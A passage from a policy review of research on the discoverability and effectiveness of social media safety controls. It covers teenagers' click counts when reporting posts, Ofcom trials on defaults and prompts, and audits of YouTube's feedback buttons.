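The expert route leaves out this searching because an expert already knows which icon or gesture to use. The range of clicks is a better indication of it. On Snapchat, two teenagers reported the content in five clicks and the third took 24, so the average of 11.3 isn't close to any of their counts. This range suggests that the form is short but that some people don't recognise the icon or gesture that opens it. Removing a screen from the form would have spared the third teenager very few clicks.

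Deleting a TikTok account took all seven teenagers between 9 and 12 clicks, compared with 5 on the expert route, and nobody needed help. Such a narrow range, well above the expert count, suggests a different problem. Dong and colleagues conclude that participants made the extra clicks before they entered the route. That fits the reporting results, but it doesn't explain why nobody deleted an account in fewer than nine clicks. Perhaps the expert count left out screens that ordinary users go through.

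The experts always began on the home screen, while the teenagers began wherever their last task had ended. A teenager already in the settings menu could save a click or two, but one deep in an unrelated menu had to leave it first.

A low click count can also hide a user's failure to find a feature without help. One teenager could not find the report option on Instagram until the researcher pointed out the three-dot menu, but still finished in four clicks, one fewer than the expert.

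A three-dot menu is easier to defend under Ofcom's codes than a long press, but these results don't show that it is easier to find. Attempts to report succeeded without help in 6 of 9 cases on TikTok and Snapchat, where the expert route began with a long press, and in 8 of 11 on Instagram and YouTube, where it began with a three-dot menu. Some teenagers also found a three-dot menu on TikTok or Snapchat, which makes the comparison even less clear.

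### Unfamiliar names and unfinished settings

Much of the difficulty in finding screen-time limits came from their names. TikTok uses "screen time", Instagram puts its limit under "Time Management", and YouTube calls its setting "Remind me to take a break". A teenager looking for "screen time" on YouTube searched the privacy settings and needed help, then said TikTok's label was much plainer.

The researchers' wording probably influenced this result, because they asked for a screen-time limit, which is close to TikTok's label. If they had asked the teenagers to make the app remind them to stop watching, YouTube's control might have been the easiest to find. Outside a study, people start with a worry, such as having stayed up until 2 a.m., and have to guess what the company calls the setting that would help.

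Experience on one app sometimes helped on another. One teenager set a limit on Instagram, expected TikTok to work the same way and set one there in four clicks. But another, who had just deleted a TikTok account, could not find how to do the same on Instagram, despite having deleted an Instagram account before. Four of the six teenagers who tried to delete an Instagram account needed help. People use some of these controls so rarely that they may have to search for them again each time.

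On Instagram, the teenagers made 4.6 clicks on average to set notifications, compared with 83 on the expert route, because they had a different task. The experts counted the clicks needed to turn off every type of notification, which took them through 22 screens, while the researchers asked the teenagers to set notifications as they liked. One teenager opened the page and left everything as it was, which took two clicks. Another used the pause button to silence notifications for a few hours at school.

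The low number therefore shows that the teenagers left most of the settings untouched, but not why. Dong and colleagues treat these attempts as falling short of the configuration needed for meaningful protection, although the teenager who changed nothing may have been content with the existing settings. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the teenagers which notifications they wanted and check whether their settings matched.

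The notification task also raises the overall success rate. It had no fixed goal, so all 17 attempts counted as completed without help. Leaving them out lowers the share of attempts completed without help from 83% to 79%.

### Five clicks or 20 to report a post on Instagram

The expert route for reporting on Instagram took five clicks. Meta's recent commitments to the European Commission almost certainly concern a different reporting tool, which was 11 to 20 clicks away.

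Dong and colleagues measured the ordinary reporting route, in which a user opens the menu beside a post, selects "Report", chooses a reason and confirms. According to The Brussels Times, the larger figure is for the notice-and-action tool for illegal content. Meta has promised to keep that tool clearly separate from reports of content that breaks its own rules, which implies that there are two reporting routes.

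Instagram's transparency reports also treat legal notices as a separate channel. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the first four reports and found 163,760 notices under Article 16 in the fourth. Instagram had about 272 million monthly users in the EU, so this was roughly one notice per 1,700 users. The number could be low because the form is hard to find or because few people wanted to use it. More than a quarter of the notices concerned intellectual property, and many of those probably came from companies.

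A legal notice also has to contain more information than an ordinary report, which helps explain why its route was longer. On the five-click route, the user gives only a reason, chosen from a menu. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested with 450 people whether AI assistants could help users choose the right legal category. Users face that difficulty only after they have found the form.

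The click counts also have different endpoints. The five clicks take the user from the home screen to a completed report, while the 11 to 20 only bring the user to the legal tool. Location may also matter, because the Indiana researchers probably tested a US version of Instagram, where the DSA does not require Meta to offer the legal tool.

Both counts can therefore be correct, but public statements have sometimes blurred the difference. The EU's technology chief announced that people "no longer need to click up to 20 times to flag illegal content", according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). That count may not match the experience of someone who had always used the menu beside a post. The announcement was also early, since Meta's deadline for the change is still months away.

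The researchers did not ask anyone to look for the legal tool, so the study does not show how many people would have found it. A user who wants to report a post on Instagram will probably take the shorter, five-click route and may never discover the legal one, because they have no obvious reason to keep looking once they have sent a report.

### A survey of 541 users

A study of eleven teenagers can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. *Navigating Social Media Privacy* (Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 541 people about nine privacy settings on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Snapchat. The settings did not include reporting, blocking or content filters, but some can protect people from abuse, such as those that control who can message a user or see their posts.

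Each participant answered questions about one platform they used. The researchers showed them a screenshot of each setting and asked whether they had ever seen it. Participants then looked for up to five of the settings, spending about two minutes on each, and rated how hard each one was to find.

The survey found that 80% of participants had never seen at least one of the settings, and 58% had never seen several. 79% had trouble finding at least one setting, and 50% had trouble with several. The researchers counted a setting as hard to find if the participant either failed to find it or found it but rated the search as difficult or very difficult, so the 79% and 50% are not failure rates.

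Figures for "at least one" setting also sound worse than the results behind them. If someone looks for four settings and each has a 30% chance of being hard to find, there is a 76% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.7⁴). The results for single settings are more useful:

| Setting | Clicks away | Had never seen it | Found it hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: who can send you messages | 4 | 16% | 8% |
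| Instagram: whether others see you are online | 4 | 43% | 64% |
| LinkedIn: who can see your post | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| LinkedIn: who can see your connections | 4 | 47% | 15% |
| TikTok: public or private account | 4 | 13% | 15% |
| X: public or private posts | 5 | 40% | 65% |

About 60 people looked for each setting, so a figure near 50% could be wrong by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The largest differences in the table are much bigger than that.

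Users reach both Instagram settings by opening their profile, then the settings, then "Messages and story replies", and only the last click differs. Yet about eight times as many people had trouble with the online-status setting as with the message setting. This is probably because people expect to find message controls under "Messages" but wouldn't think to look there to hide that they are online.

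More than half of participants had trouble finding LinkedIn's control over who can see a post, although it was only two clicks away and most had seen it before. The control is in the window for writing a post, so anyone who searched the settings menu was probably looking in the wrong place. Few participants had trouble finding the setting for who can see a user's connections, though nearly half had never seen it before.

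Across the whole survey, people who had seen fewer settings tended to have trouble finding a larger number of them. The correlation was moderate (r = −0.33), so differences in awareness account for about 11% of the variation in difficulty. TikTok was the only platform without a significant correlation. Its users could often find settings they had never seen, which Charnsethikul and colleagues attribute to clear labels. On TikTok the option to make an account private is called "Private account", while on X it is under "Audience and tagging".

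The researchers also stress that people who wanted more privacy had more trouble finding the settings, but the correlation is very weak (r = 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation). Differences between platforms were generally larger than differences between groups of users, which suggests that companies could fix much of the problem through better design.

The findability results depend partly on participants' honesty and on whether they recognised the right setting. Of the 541 participants, 325 volunteered to describe their routes, and only 59 of their 1,296 descriptions led to the wrong setting. The researchers also excluded people who had spent very little time on a search, such as less than 19 seconds looking for Instagram's private-account option. This removed careless answers but may also have removed some people who knew where to go.

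Awareness may have improved over time. In this survey, 41% of Facebook users had never seen its advertising settings, whereas 74% did not know about them in a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. But the questions differed, and a screenshot may remind people of a setting they would not recognise from a description.

Even people who know a setting well may be wrong about how it is set. In earlier research that Charnsethikul and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues found that 67% of the Facebook posts they checked had a different audience from the one the user wanted, usually a wider one. The same could happen with a content filter, and a user who wrongly believes it is on has no reason to look for it.

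### How to test Meta's two-click form

The LinkedIn result suggests that people may still struggle to find Meta's legal reporting tool even if Meta keeps its promise to put it within two clicks. A regulator can quickly check the number of clicks, but a short route helps only people who know where to click first.

Dong and colleagues propose a method for checking both, which they call a wayfinding audit. An expert records the shortest route and notes any dark patterns along it. Ordinary users then attempt the same task, and the auditor compares what the route requires with what users experienced and where they ended up. Checking where they ended up would identify users who sent a report under Meta's own rules while believing it was a legal notice.

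To test Meta's form, the auditor could show people in the EU a post that threatens someone and ask them to report it as illegal. The instructions should not use the words on Meta's buttons, because that would show people which ones to press. The auditor would record which tool people opened first, how many sent a valid notice and what the rest thought they had sent.

A small audit can find serious faults but cannot measure how common they are. If a fault stops three in ten people, a test with seven participants has a 92% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.7⁷). Three participants tried to report something on Snapchat, and a test of that size has a 66% chance. An auditor might need about 385 people to estimate the completion rate to within five percentage points. The Commission could afford a test that large, and Meta could run one easily. Meta could also count how many users open the form and how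 many send it.

In their audit, Dong and colleagues found dark patterns on every app, but they classified even choosing a reason and confirming a report as obstruction. Moderators need to know what is wrong with a post, and Ofcom's codes allow steps that are reasonably necessary. The researchers accept that extra work for users can be legitimate, for example when it protects an account. A regulator who relied on their labels alone could treat a useful question the same way as a message that tells people to see a lawyer.

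### People the studies leave out

Neither study reports separate results for disabled people. Dong and colleagues recorded each teenager's age, type of phone and familiarity with safety settings. Charnsethikul and colleagues compared participants by age, gender, education and several other characteristics, but not by disability. In related research, Mildner and colleagues (2025) compared how people with and without ADHD recognise and avoid dark patterns.

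Counting clicks would also underestimate the effort for someone who uses a screen reader. A sighted user can quickly spot "Report" at the bottom of a menu, while a blind user may have to listen to every item above it before making the same single click. An audit that included blind users would need to record how long they took and how many items they moved through. This matters for enforcement in the UK, where Ofcom's codes require reporting tools to work with screen readers.

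The teenage study did not cover older people, and only 25 of the 541 survey participants were 65 or over. The survey suggests that older people may have more difficulty finding the settings. On average, participants aged 45 and over had seen a smaller share of the settings than younger participants had, by 10 percentage points, and spent longer looking for them.

The survey's participants were probably better at this kind of task than most people. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to be fluent in English and have completed at least 200 earlier studies. Two-thirds had a degree. The teenagers came mainly from families that had already agreed to hear about research. They were also reporting mostly harmless content from accounts that weren't their own. Someone who has just received a threat might search more persistently or give up sooner out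 of fear.

Participants in both studies were also told what to look for. The finding that 70% of reporting attempts succeeded without help therefore does not cover people who would never have thought of reporting. Several of the teenagers said they planned to use features they had discovered during the session, and Dong and colleagues infer that neither lack of interest nor lack of ability had stopped them from using the features before. That is plausible, but the researchers met each teenager only once and did not check whether they went on to use them. Randomised trials can test more directly whether showing people a feature leads them to use it.

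## Experiments on placement, prompts and defaults

Since 2022, Ofcom has published a series of randomised trials on how screen design affects people's use of safety features. It ran most of them with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies research on decision-making to public policy. Participants use a mock social network, and the researchers vary how prominent a tool is, when a prompt appears or which option is preselected. Several trials inform Ofcom's work on the user empowerment duties.

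### How a trial on a mock platform works

The researchers randomly divide participants into groups, called arms, and show each arm a different version of the same screen. With several hundred people in each arm, the arms should be similar in age, habits and attitudes. If clearly more people in one arm choose a filter, the researchers can attribute the difference to the design.

That conclusion is harder to draw from comparisons of real platforms. TikTok users could find privacy settings more easily than X users, but the two apps differ in their labels, menus and audiences. Ofcom also cannot change Instagram's layout for half of its users to test the effect. On a mock platform, researchers can change one label and leave everything else the same.

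The drawback is that participants know they are in a study. Someone paid to scroll through 24 posts may read a settings page that they would skip at home. Ofcom therefore said in *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) that it has more confidence in the relative effects of different designs than in the exact size of those effects. Suppose 4% of participants check their settings without a prompt and 20% with one. On a real app the figures might be 1% and 4%, but the prompt would still help.

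That reasoning works only if the artificial setting affects every arm in the same way. If paid participants click on a pop-up because they think it is part of their task, the study exaggerates the effect of having a prompt at all. A comparison between two prompts is less prone to this bias, because participants in both arms see a pop-up.

### Making the report button easier to notice

Ofcom's *Behavioural insights for online safety* (2022) covers its first trials, which tested alert messages and reporting tools on a mock video-sharing platform. According to Verian, the research company that ran them, people reported harmful videos more often when the report button was more prominent. A short interactive tutorial on using the reporting tool also increased reporting.

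A prominent button probably helps people who would report a video if they noticed the option, while a tutorial can also help those who don't know what to report or how.

Placement can matter more than wording. In Ofcom's *Boosting children's safety online* (2024), 1,807 children aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock platform that linked to a help centre in small text at the bottom of the page. Only 0.5% clicked the link. Very few clicked even after the researchers reworded it without changing the design, presumably because most children never read it.

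More reports or clicks are not always an improvement, since some people may not need the tool. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2021) dealt with this problem by scoring how many settings participants chose correctly for a fictional user with particular preferences. Clearer navigation and more prominent controls improved their scores. This method can show whether people are able to choose settings that match a given preference, but not whether they have such preferences themselves.

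### Adults' first choice of content setting

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 3,500 UK adults in late 2023. As participants signed up to a mock platform called WeConnect, they chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts, including 12 sensitive posts for those who had chosen all content and two for those who had chosen reduced. The sensitive posts contained hate, violence or misinformation. At the end, participants could keep or change their setting with one click.

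| Version of the sign-up page | Chose reduced content | Kept their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing preselected, examples of sensitive content behind a "Learn more" link | 24% | 87% |
| "All content types" preselected | 15% | 87% |
| Examples shown on the page | 29% | 88% |
| Examples in a compulsory tutorial | 27% | 91% |
| Examples in a tutorial people could skip | 25% | 85% |

Preselecting the "all content" option cut the share of people who chose the filter by more than a third. People may have kept it to save effort, or taken it as the platform's recommendation.

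Showing examples on the page had the opposite effect, although it did not improve understanding. When participants later sorted eight descriptions of posts as sensitive or not, every arm did about equally well. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that people already knew what sensitive content was but did not think about it when choosing. The examples drew their attention to it, whereas only five people in the first arm clicked "Learn more". The evidence for the examples' effect is weaker than for the default's, because the difference was smaller and the researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made.

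The tutorials made no significant difference to either outcome. One reason is that 73% of the people who could skip the tutorial did so.

### Why first choices stuck

The trial mainly tested whether people would correct a choice that the design had influenced. The researchers expected more changes in the group with all content preselected, because some people there would find they disliked what they saw.

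The default steered roughly one person in ten away from the filter. If all of them had switched to it after browsing, about 22% of the group given that default would have changed their setting. Only 13% did, the same as in the group with nothing preselected. With about 700 people in each group, the trial could have missed the effect if only a few of those steered away had switched, but it would probably have detected it if most had.

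After seeing the feed, 320 people across all five arms turned the reduced-content filter on and 111 turned it off, raising the share using it from 24% to about 30%. Of those who turned it on, 43% said that something had upset them. Of those who turned it off, 65% were curious to see what would change.

One possible reason people generally kept their settings is that most don't care much which one they have. In a separate survey for Ofcom, 66% of people who knew about content controls but had never used them said they didn't need any. Another is that neither option suited them. A person who wants to avoid violent videos but follow political arguments has no good choice between "all" and "reduced", so she may as well keep her current setting.

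The researchers later recruited another 700 people and preselected reduced content for all of them. About 42% accepted it, and 85% then kept their first choice. The share of people choosing the same filter ranged from 15% to 42%, depending on which option the researchers preselected. The comparison with this later group is less reliable because the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, if a platform preselects "all content", low uptake of its filter does not show that few people want the filter.

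### Prompts to review a setting

Many users signed up years ago. A second trial, described in Ofcom's *On-platform interventions for content controls* (2024), tested whether a pop-up could get people to check their settings while browsing. All 3,602 adults started with settings that showed all content types, and half of the 24 posts in their feed were sensitive. They could open the settings at any time through a gear icon.

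Participants in four of the five arms also saw a prompt. One message told people that they could choose how much sensitive content they saw. The other said, "It takes just two steps to check and update your content settings." Each appeared either after the first post, which was always harmless, or after the participant disliked a sensitive post. People who disliked no sensitive posts saw the later prompt after the last one.

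| Share who checked their settings | Message about choice | Message about ease |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt after the first post | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Prompt after a disliked or final sensitive post | 17.5% | 25.2% |

Without a prompt, 4.3% checked. The message about ease worked better overall, which suggests that many people expect changing a setting to be a chore. Timing made a significant difference only for this message. People who have just seen something unpleasant have a reason to act, and may do so if they know it will be quick.

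Timing had a larger effect on what people did next. Of those prompted later, 13.3% finished with reduced sensitive content, compared with 6.8% of those prompted at the start. People in the early group were asked to decide about a feed they had hardly seen.

The prompts also brought people's settings closer to what they said they wanted. In the survey afterwards, 49% said they were usually comfortable with reduced sensitive content and 39% with all content. The final setting matched this answer for 36% of people who saw no prompt and about 46% of those who did. This is a useful gain, but about half of the prompted group still had a setting that did not match. Asking what people are "comfortable with" is also an imprecise way to find out what they want, and the researchers counted everyone who answered "don't know" as a mismatch.

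Many participants seem to have dismissed the pop-up without taking it in. Only about 40% of those who saw one could later identify content settings as something they could change on WeConnect.

More people dropped out of the prompted arms, perhaps because some took the pop-up for a technical fault. On average, about 704 people completed each prompted arm, compared with 787 in the arm without a prompt. The extra dropout could have inflated the results if those who left were the least willing to check. But if the arms started out equal in size and none of the extra dropouts would have checked, the average checking rate with a prompt would fall only from about 20% to 18%.

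About a fifth of the people who saw a prompt found it moderately or very annoying. Each person saw only one, so the trial can't show how quickly people would start to ignore repeated prompts.

### How an easier "Hide Post" button weakened reporting

More of the adults in that trial had acted on particular people or posts than had changed a general setting. On real platforms, 55% had blocked someone and 52% had pressed a button such as "Not interested", while 22% had changed how much sensitive content they saw. Making the tools for single posts easier to use might therefore seem the best way to give people more control.

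Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers made a "Hide Post" tool easier to access and use. Participants hid more posts in total, but the number of people using the tool did not rise. The change helped people who were already inclined to hide posts. Ofcom concluded that better access alone is not enough to get more people to use such tools.

It also had the unwanted effect of reducing participants' use of the blocking and reporting tools. Economists call this substitution, which means using more of one thing and less of another that meets the same need. Someone who wants an upsetting post off her screen can hide it, report it or block its author. If hiding becomes the quickest option, she may do only that.

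The three tools affect other people differently. If the councillor hides the post that names her street, she no longer sees it, but it stays up for others and the platform doesn't learn about the threat. The man who wrote it can still contact her, because she hasn't blocked him.

The harm from lost reports depends on how many people see the post. Suppose, using invented figures, that each viewer has a 5% chance of reporting a threat, and an easier hide button cuts that to 3%. If 1,000 people see the post, the platform will almost certainly still receive at least one report. If only ten people see it, the chance of at least one report falls from 40% to 26% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ and 1 − 0.97¹⁰). This suggests that hiding posts instead of reporting them does the most damage in small groups and private conversations, where few others could report the content.

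In the same trial, Ofcom found that follow-up prompts, combined with feedback on what hiding a post had done, more than made up for the fall in blocking and reporting. A prompt can remind people that they have options besides hiding, just when they have shown that they object to a post. Feedback gives them a reason to keep using the tools, since someone who sees no change after hiding a post may decide that none of the tools work. Participants interviewed for Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* also wanted an explanation of what difference such tools would make to their experience.

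A platform that measures only how often people use the button it has redesigned could report an improvement because users hid more posts, even though its moderators received less information about dangerous content. To detect this problem, the platform would need to count blocks and reports in the same test.

### Children and preselected options

Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) covers a trial with 2,403 children aged 13 to 17. While signing up to VidScroll, a mock video app, they chose between "Show all content types" and "Don't recommend harmful content". The four arms added one change at a time.

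| Version of the sign-up page | All children choosing "Don't recommend" | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show all" listed first, nothing preselected | 51% | 55% | 48% |
| "Don't recommend" listed first | 54% | 57% | 51% |
| Also preselected | 69% | 70% | 68% |
| Also with a message that harmful content would still be available | 63% | 72% | 55% |

The order of the options made no significant difference, but preselecting the safer option raised the share of children who chose it by 15 percentage points. Children spent a median of six or seven seconds on the page, and only 13 of them clicked to learn what "harmful content" meant. Deciding so quickly, many probably accepted the option already selected. But of the children who accepted the preselected option in the arm without the message, only 14% said they chose it because it was preselected, while 53% said they didn't like harmful content.

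The message was meant to reassure children that they could still look for the content themselves. It seems to have backfired, although the overall drop of six points could be due to chance. The drop was 13 points among boys, while the girls' figure hardly changed. Perhaps the message made some boys think about what they would miss. The researchers had not designed the trial to compare boys and girls, so another trial would need to confirm the difference.

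Nearly a third of the children rejected the safer option even when it was preselected. When asked why, 57% of them said they wanted to see what was on VidScroll, 42% that they knew they could change the setting later, 37% that they already saw harmful content on other platforms, and 35% that they didn't want to miss what their friends were seeing. One child wrote, "It's for babies if you turn it on."

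A child who starts with all content and plans to change the setting later may never get round to it. In the same trial, 16% of children said this had stopped them changing settings on real platforms. Few of the adults on WeConnect changed their setting, even when the researchers asked them directly and one click was enough.

The share of children choosing the safer option may be too high in every arm, because some may have chosen what they thought a parent would want to see. The researchers recruited the children through their parents, who handed over the device and took it back at the end.

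### Keeping a setting without wanting it

Ofcom's largest trial of defaults, reported in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), compared 3,201 adults with 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and January 2026. Every participant started with protective settings that hid their location, kept them out of friend suggestions and restricted messages from strangers. After six posts, a pop-up told participants that their settings had been updated and invited them to review the settings.

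About three-quarters of both adults and children did so. Of those who looked, 92% changed nothing, with no difference between the age groups.

Three-quarters is far more than the 16–25% who checked their settings on WeConnect. The later pop-up announced a change, and people could not close it for the first five seconds. The gap between the two trials illustrates why Ofcom distrusts the absolute figures, which depend heavily on such details.

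Three of the four arms also received warnings about the risks of turning a setting off, and two of those three had an extra step to confirm the change. None of these measures had a significant effect. With a final confirmation screen, the share who turned off any setting fell from 6.6% to 4.4% among children aged 13 to 15 but rose from 5.1% to 7.4% among those aged 16 and 17, so both changes may be due to chance. Only about 6% of all participants turned anything off, so the experiment would probably not have detected the effect of a warning that prevented a quarter of those changes. The result is therefore not good evidence against Ofcom's recommendation that platforms give children such information.

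The follow-up survey raises doubts about whether people kept the settings because they wanted them. According to Verian's *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026), 45% of the adults who left every messaging setting on said that, in real life, they wanted people they weren't connected with to be able to message them, which the setting they had kept would prevent.

Some of them may have misunderstood the setting, since about three in ten adults answered a question about messaging settings incorrectly. Others may have seen no point in changing it, because nobody could send messages on the mock platform. The survey answers are not fully reliable either, since only 56% of the 72 adults who turned off a messaging protection said they wanted messages from strangers. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that nearly everyone likes a default just because nearly everyone keeps it.

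Another trial shows that a default can affect what people see even when it doesn't change their final decision. Ofcom's *Default effects and alert messages* (2023) reports on 2,800 adults who used a video platform that warned them about potentially harmful videos. When the platform skipped those videos automatically, significantly more people avoided them. When it played them automatically, about as many people skipped them as when they had to choose for themselves, but substantially more saw some of the content first.

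### Choices by category, wording and visual cues

The binary choice on WeConnect may have been part of why people cared so little about it. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) describes a trial with more than 3,650 UK adults that compared layouts, wording and levels of detail. A more detailed set of choices worked best, with more than seven in ten participants using it to reduce their exposure to sensitive content. Changing the wording had no effect. Visual cues led more people to choose safer settings, but some found them less trustworthy.

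The detailed choice probably works because people give up less when they use it. Someone can see less violence without losing the political arguments that a single "reduced content" switch might also hide. This supports the measure in Ofcom's draft code that would let adults filter categories separately.

However, if the figure of seven in ten includes anyone who reduced even one category, a longer list gives each person more chances to be counted. If each person had a 22% chance of reducing each of five categories independently, 71% would reduce at least one (1 − 0.78⁵). The figure could therefore be this high even if people were no keener to avoid any particular kind of content than they had been on WeConnect. A fairer comparison would measure how much sensitive content each person would see with their chosen settings.

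Wording made a difference on WeConnect's pop-up but not here, possibly because people can ignore a pop-up, so its message has to persuade them to act at all. On a page where they have to choose anyway, they can look straight at the options. The trust problem with visual cues also matters beyond one screen, because people who suspect that a platform is steering them may choose the safer setting today but disregard the next prompt.

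### What a mock feed leaves out

Participants had no friends on these platforms and nobody to impress, and their choices had no consequences after the session. This is especially important for teenagers, since a third of those who rejected the safer option on VidScroll were worried about missing what their friends saw. If that pressure is stronger on a real platform, more teenagers will probably override a protective default there than did in the trials.

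The content was also milder and less personal than some of what people meet online. For ethical reasons, the researchers on WeConnect left out material that could put participants at risk of serious harm, and the children's feeds contained nothing harmful. Adults saw three kinds of sensitive post, of which only hate falls within the user empowerment duties and none concerned eating disorders. The results may therefore not apply to a person recovering from anorexia, who could have a much stronger preference about her feed than the average participant. Unlike the councillor, no participant received a threat aimed at them.

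Participants were more attentive than ordinary users, partly by design. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and in the check-and-update trial they also removed those who finished in less than 40% of the typical time for their arm. This makes the data cleaner, but it leaves out people who rush through screens, and a prompt on a real app has to reach them. The same trial began by having everyone like, dislike and repost something, which made them more active than participants in similar trials.

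The sessions were also short. Children took about eight minutes over the whole VidScroll study and spent a median of 65 seconds on the feed. What people do with a setting in a few minutes may not predict what they would do over six months, when they might become annoyed enough to change it or forget that it exists. On a real platform, people also learn whether their reports lead to anything, and repeated rejections could discourage them from reporting. A single session can't reproduce that effect.

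### Field experiments on real platforms

In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025), a browser extension randomly hid toxic content in people's ordinary Facebook, Twitter and YouTube feeds for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts were less toxic. A separate survey experiment found that toxic content arouses curiosity, which was also a common reason for turning off the filter on WeConnect.

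This experiment overcomes two limits of the mock feeds, since it used real content and lasted for weeks. But the extension hid the content automatically, so the results can't show whether people would have found and used a filter themselves. The results suggest that platforms have a reason not to make such a filter too prominent, because people who used it might see fewer advertisements.

A UK government trial tested social media restrictions in 309 households. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that teenagers spent a month with either a 15-minute daily limit on each app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or no social media apps. All three groups reported better sleep and concentration, though many teenagers felt cut off from their friends. The mock platforms could not reproduce that isolation. Because the trial assigned the limits, it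 doesn't show how many teenagers would set one for themselves or keep it.

Neither experiment varied how easy a control was to find or which option was preselected. Platforms are best placed to test this. Instagram, for example, could show the message about two easy steps to a random set of users after they dislike a post, then check three months later who had changed their settings and who had changed them back. It could also count blocks and reports over the same period to see whether the substitution in the "Hide Post" trial happens among people who know the person they would be reporting.

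## Whether the controls do what they promise

Suppose the councillor has blocked the man who threatened her and pressed "Not interested" on several of the insults in her feed. These controls are effective if the man can no longer contact her and she sees fewer posts like the ones she rejected. Effectiveness is separate from discoverability, because a button that is easy to find may still do nothing.

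The councillor may not be able to tell whether the controls worked. If the insults stop, the platform may have responded to her, or the strangers may have lost interest. If another appears, the platform may have ignored her, or it may have held back nine others.

### How researchers test a control

To test a block, a researcher can set up two accounts, use one to block the other, and try to make contact from the blocked account and from a new one. To test a topic filter, they can turn it on and repeat their earlier searches and scrolling. Researchers often call these scripted accounts avatars. Ofcom commissioned a pilot of the method, and Ofcom's *Avatar Methodology* describes accounts modelled on the interests and behaviour of real children.

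Researchers can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a platform recommends to them. This captures the habits of many real people, though it misses what they see in phone apps, and volunteers may differ from other users.

Tests of feed controls need a comparison group because recommendations change even when people don't use the controls. If a user presses a button to reject a dieting video and sees 20% fewer dieting videos the next week, the drop might have happened without the button. Researchers can check by comparing that user with similar users who didn't press it.

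The company's promise also has to be specific enough to test. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety blogs that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. Lexie Matsumoto, a researcher on a later audit, complained of phrases such as "We make it difficult" with no description of the measure (*Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

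### Sliders that did nothing

People can be pleased with a control that does not work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for adjusting how popular the posts were. For some participants, the slider only shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked, and the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

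Participants often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations, even if their slider was random. A platform with a broken control may therefore receive few complaints about it.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Each participant had a working slider, a random slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. Satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale between any two groups.

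The researchers used these groups to test why a useless control might please people. The swap button made no practical difference to satisfaction, so the enjoyment of clicking did not explain the effect. Shuffling the feed for people who had no control made no practical difference either, which ruled out random order as the explanation. People who had a slider but did not use it were also no more satisfied.

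Only people who used a slider were more satisfied, and only slightly. Hsu and colleagues think these users expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. This was the best of the four explanations they tested, but they did not measure expectations directly, because asking people what they expect can change their expectations. Only about three in ten people with a slider used it, which helps explain the small average effect.

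The 2018 effect may have been larger because that feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving a slider, even a random one, had the real benefit of showing people more posts. In the later experiment, people could see more posts by scrolling. A small effect also fits *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a report of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

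Even so, a regulator should not accept a satisfaction survey as proof that a control works. In the 2025 experiment, the random slider increased people's sense of control by about as much as the working one, so their ratings would not have shown which slider worked. YouTube answered a critical audit of its child safety features by citing the 84% of parents who agreed that its supervised accounts gave them confidence, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. That figure measures parents' confidence, which they may have even in a tool that fails.

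Even when a design works, how much people like it can also differ from how much it affects them. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), participants who tried changes to TikTok's feed liked paginated scrolling best, but its measured effects were more subtle.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask people why they use a feature and how they think it works, then compare the answers with what the feature does. This would identify users who wrongly believe that "Not interested" removes a whole subject from the feed. The experiments tested a slider with instant results, so the placebo effect could be stronger or weaker for a button whose results users can't see.

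### YouTube's feedback buttons

The main benchmark for such buttons comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos.

Every volunteer saw the same button, but its effect depended on their group. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that a click sent YouTube one of four signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a comparison group, the click sent nothing. The extension recorded almost 568 million later recommendations. The researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos to determine when a new recommendation resembled a rejected one.

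Compared with the button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

"Don't recommend channel" probably did better because it identifies a specific source. When a user presses "Not interested", the system has to infer whether they objected to the subject, the presenter or that one video. If the button affects only that video, YouTube should tell users, since many will press it hoping for more, even if YouTube never promised that it would remove a subject.

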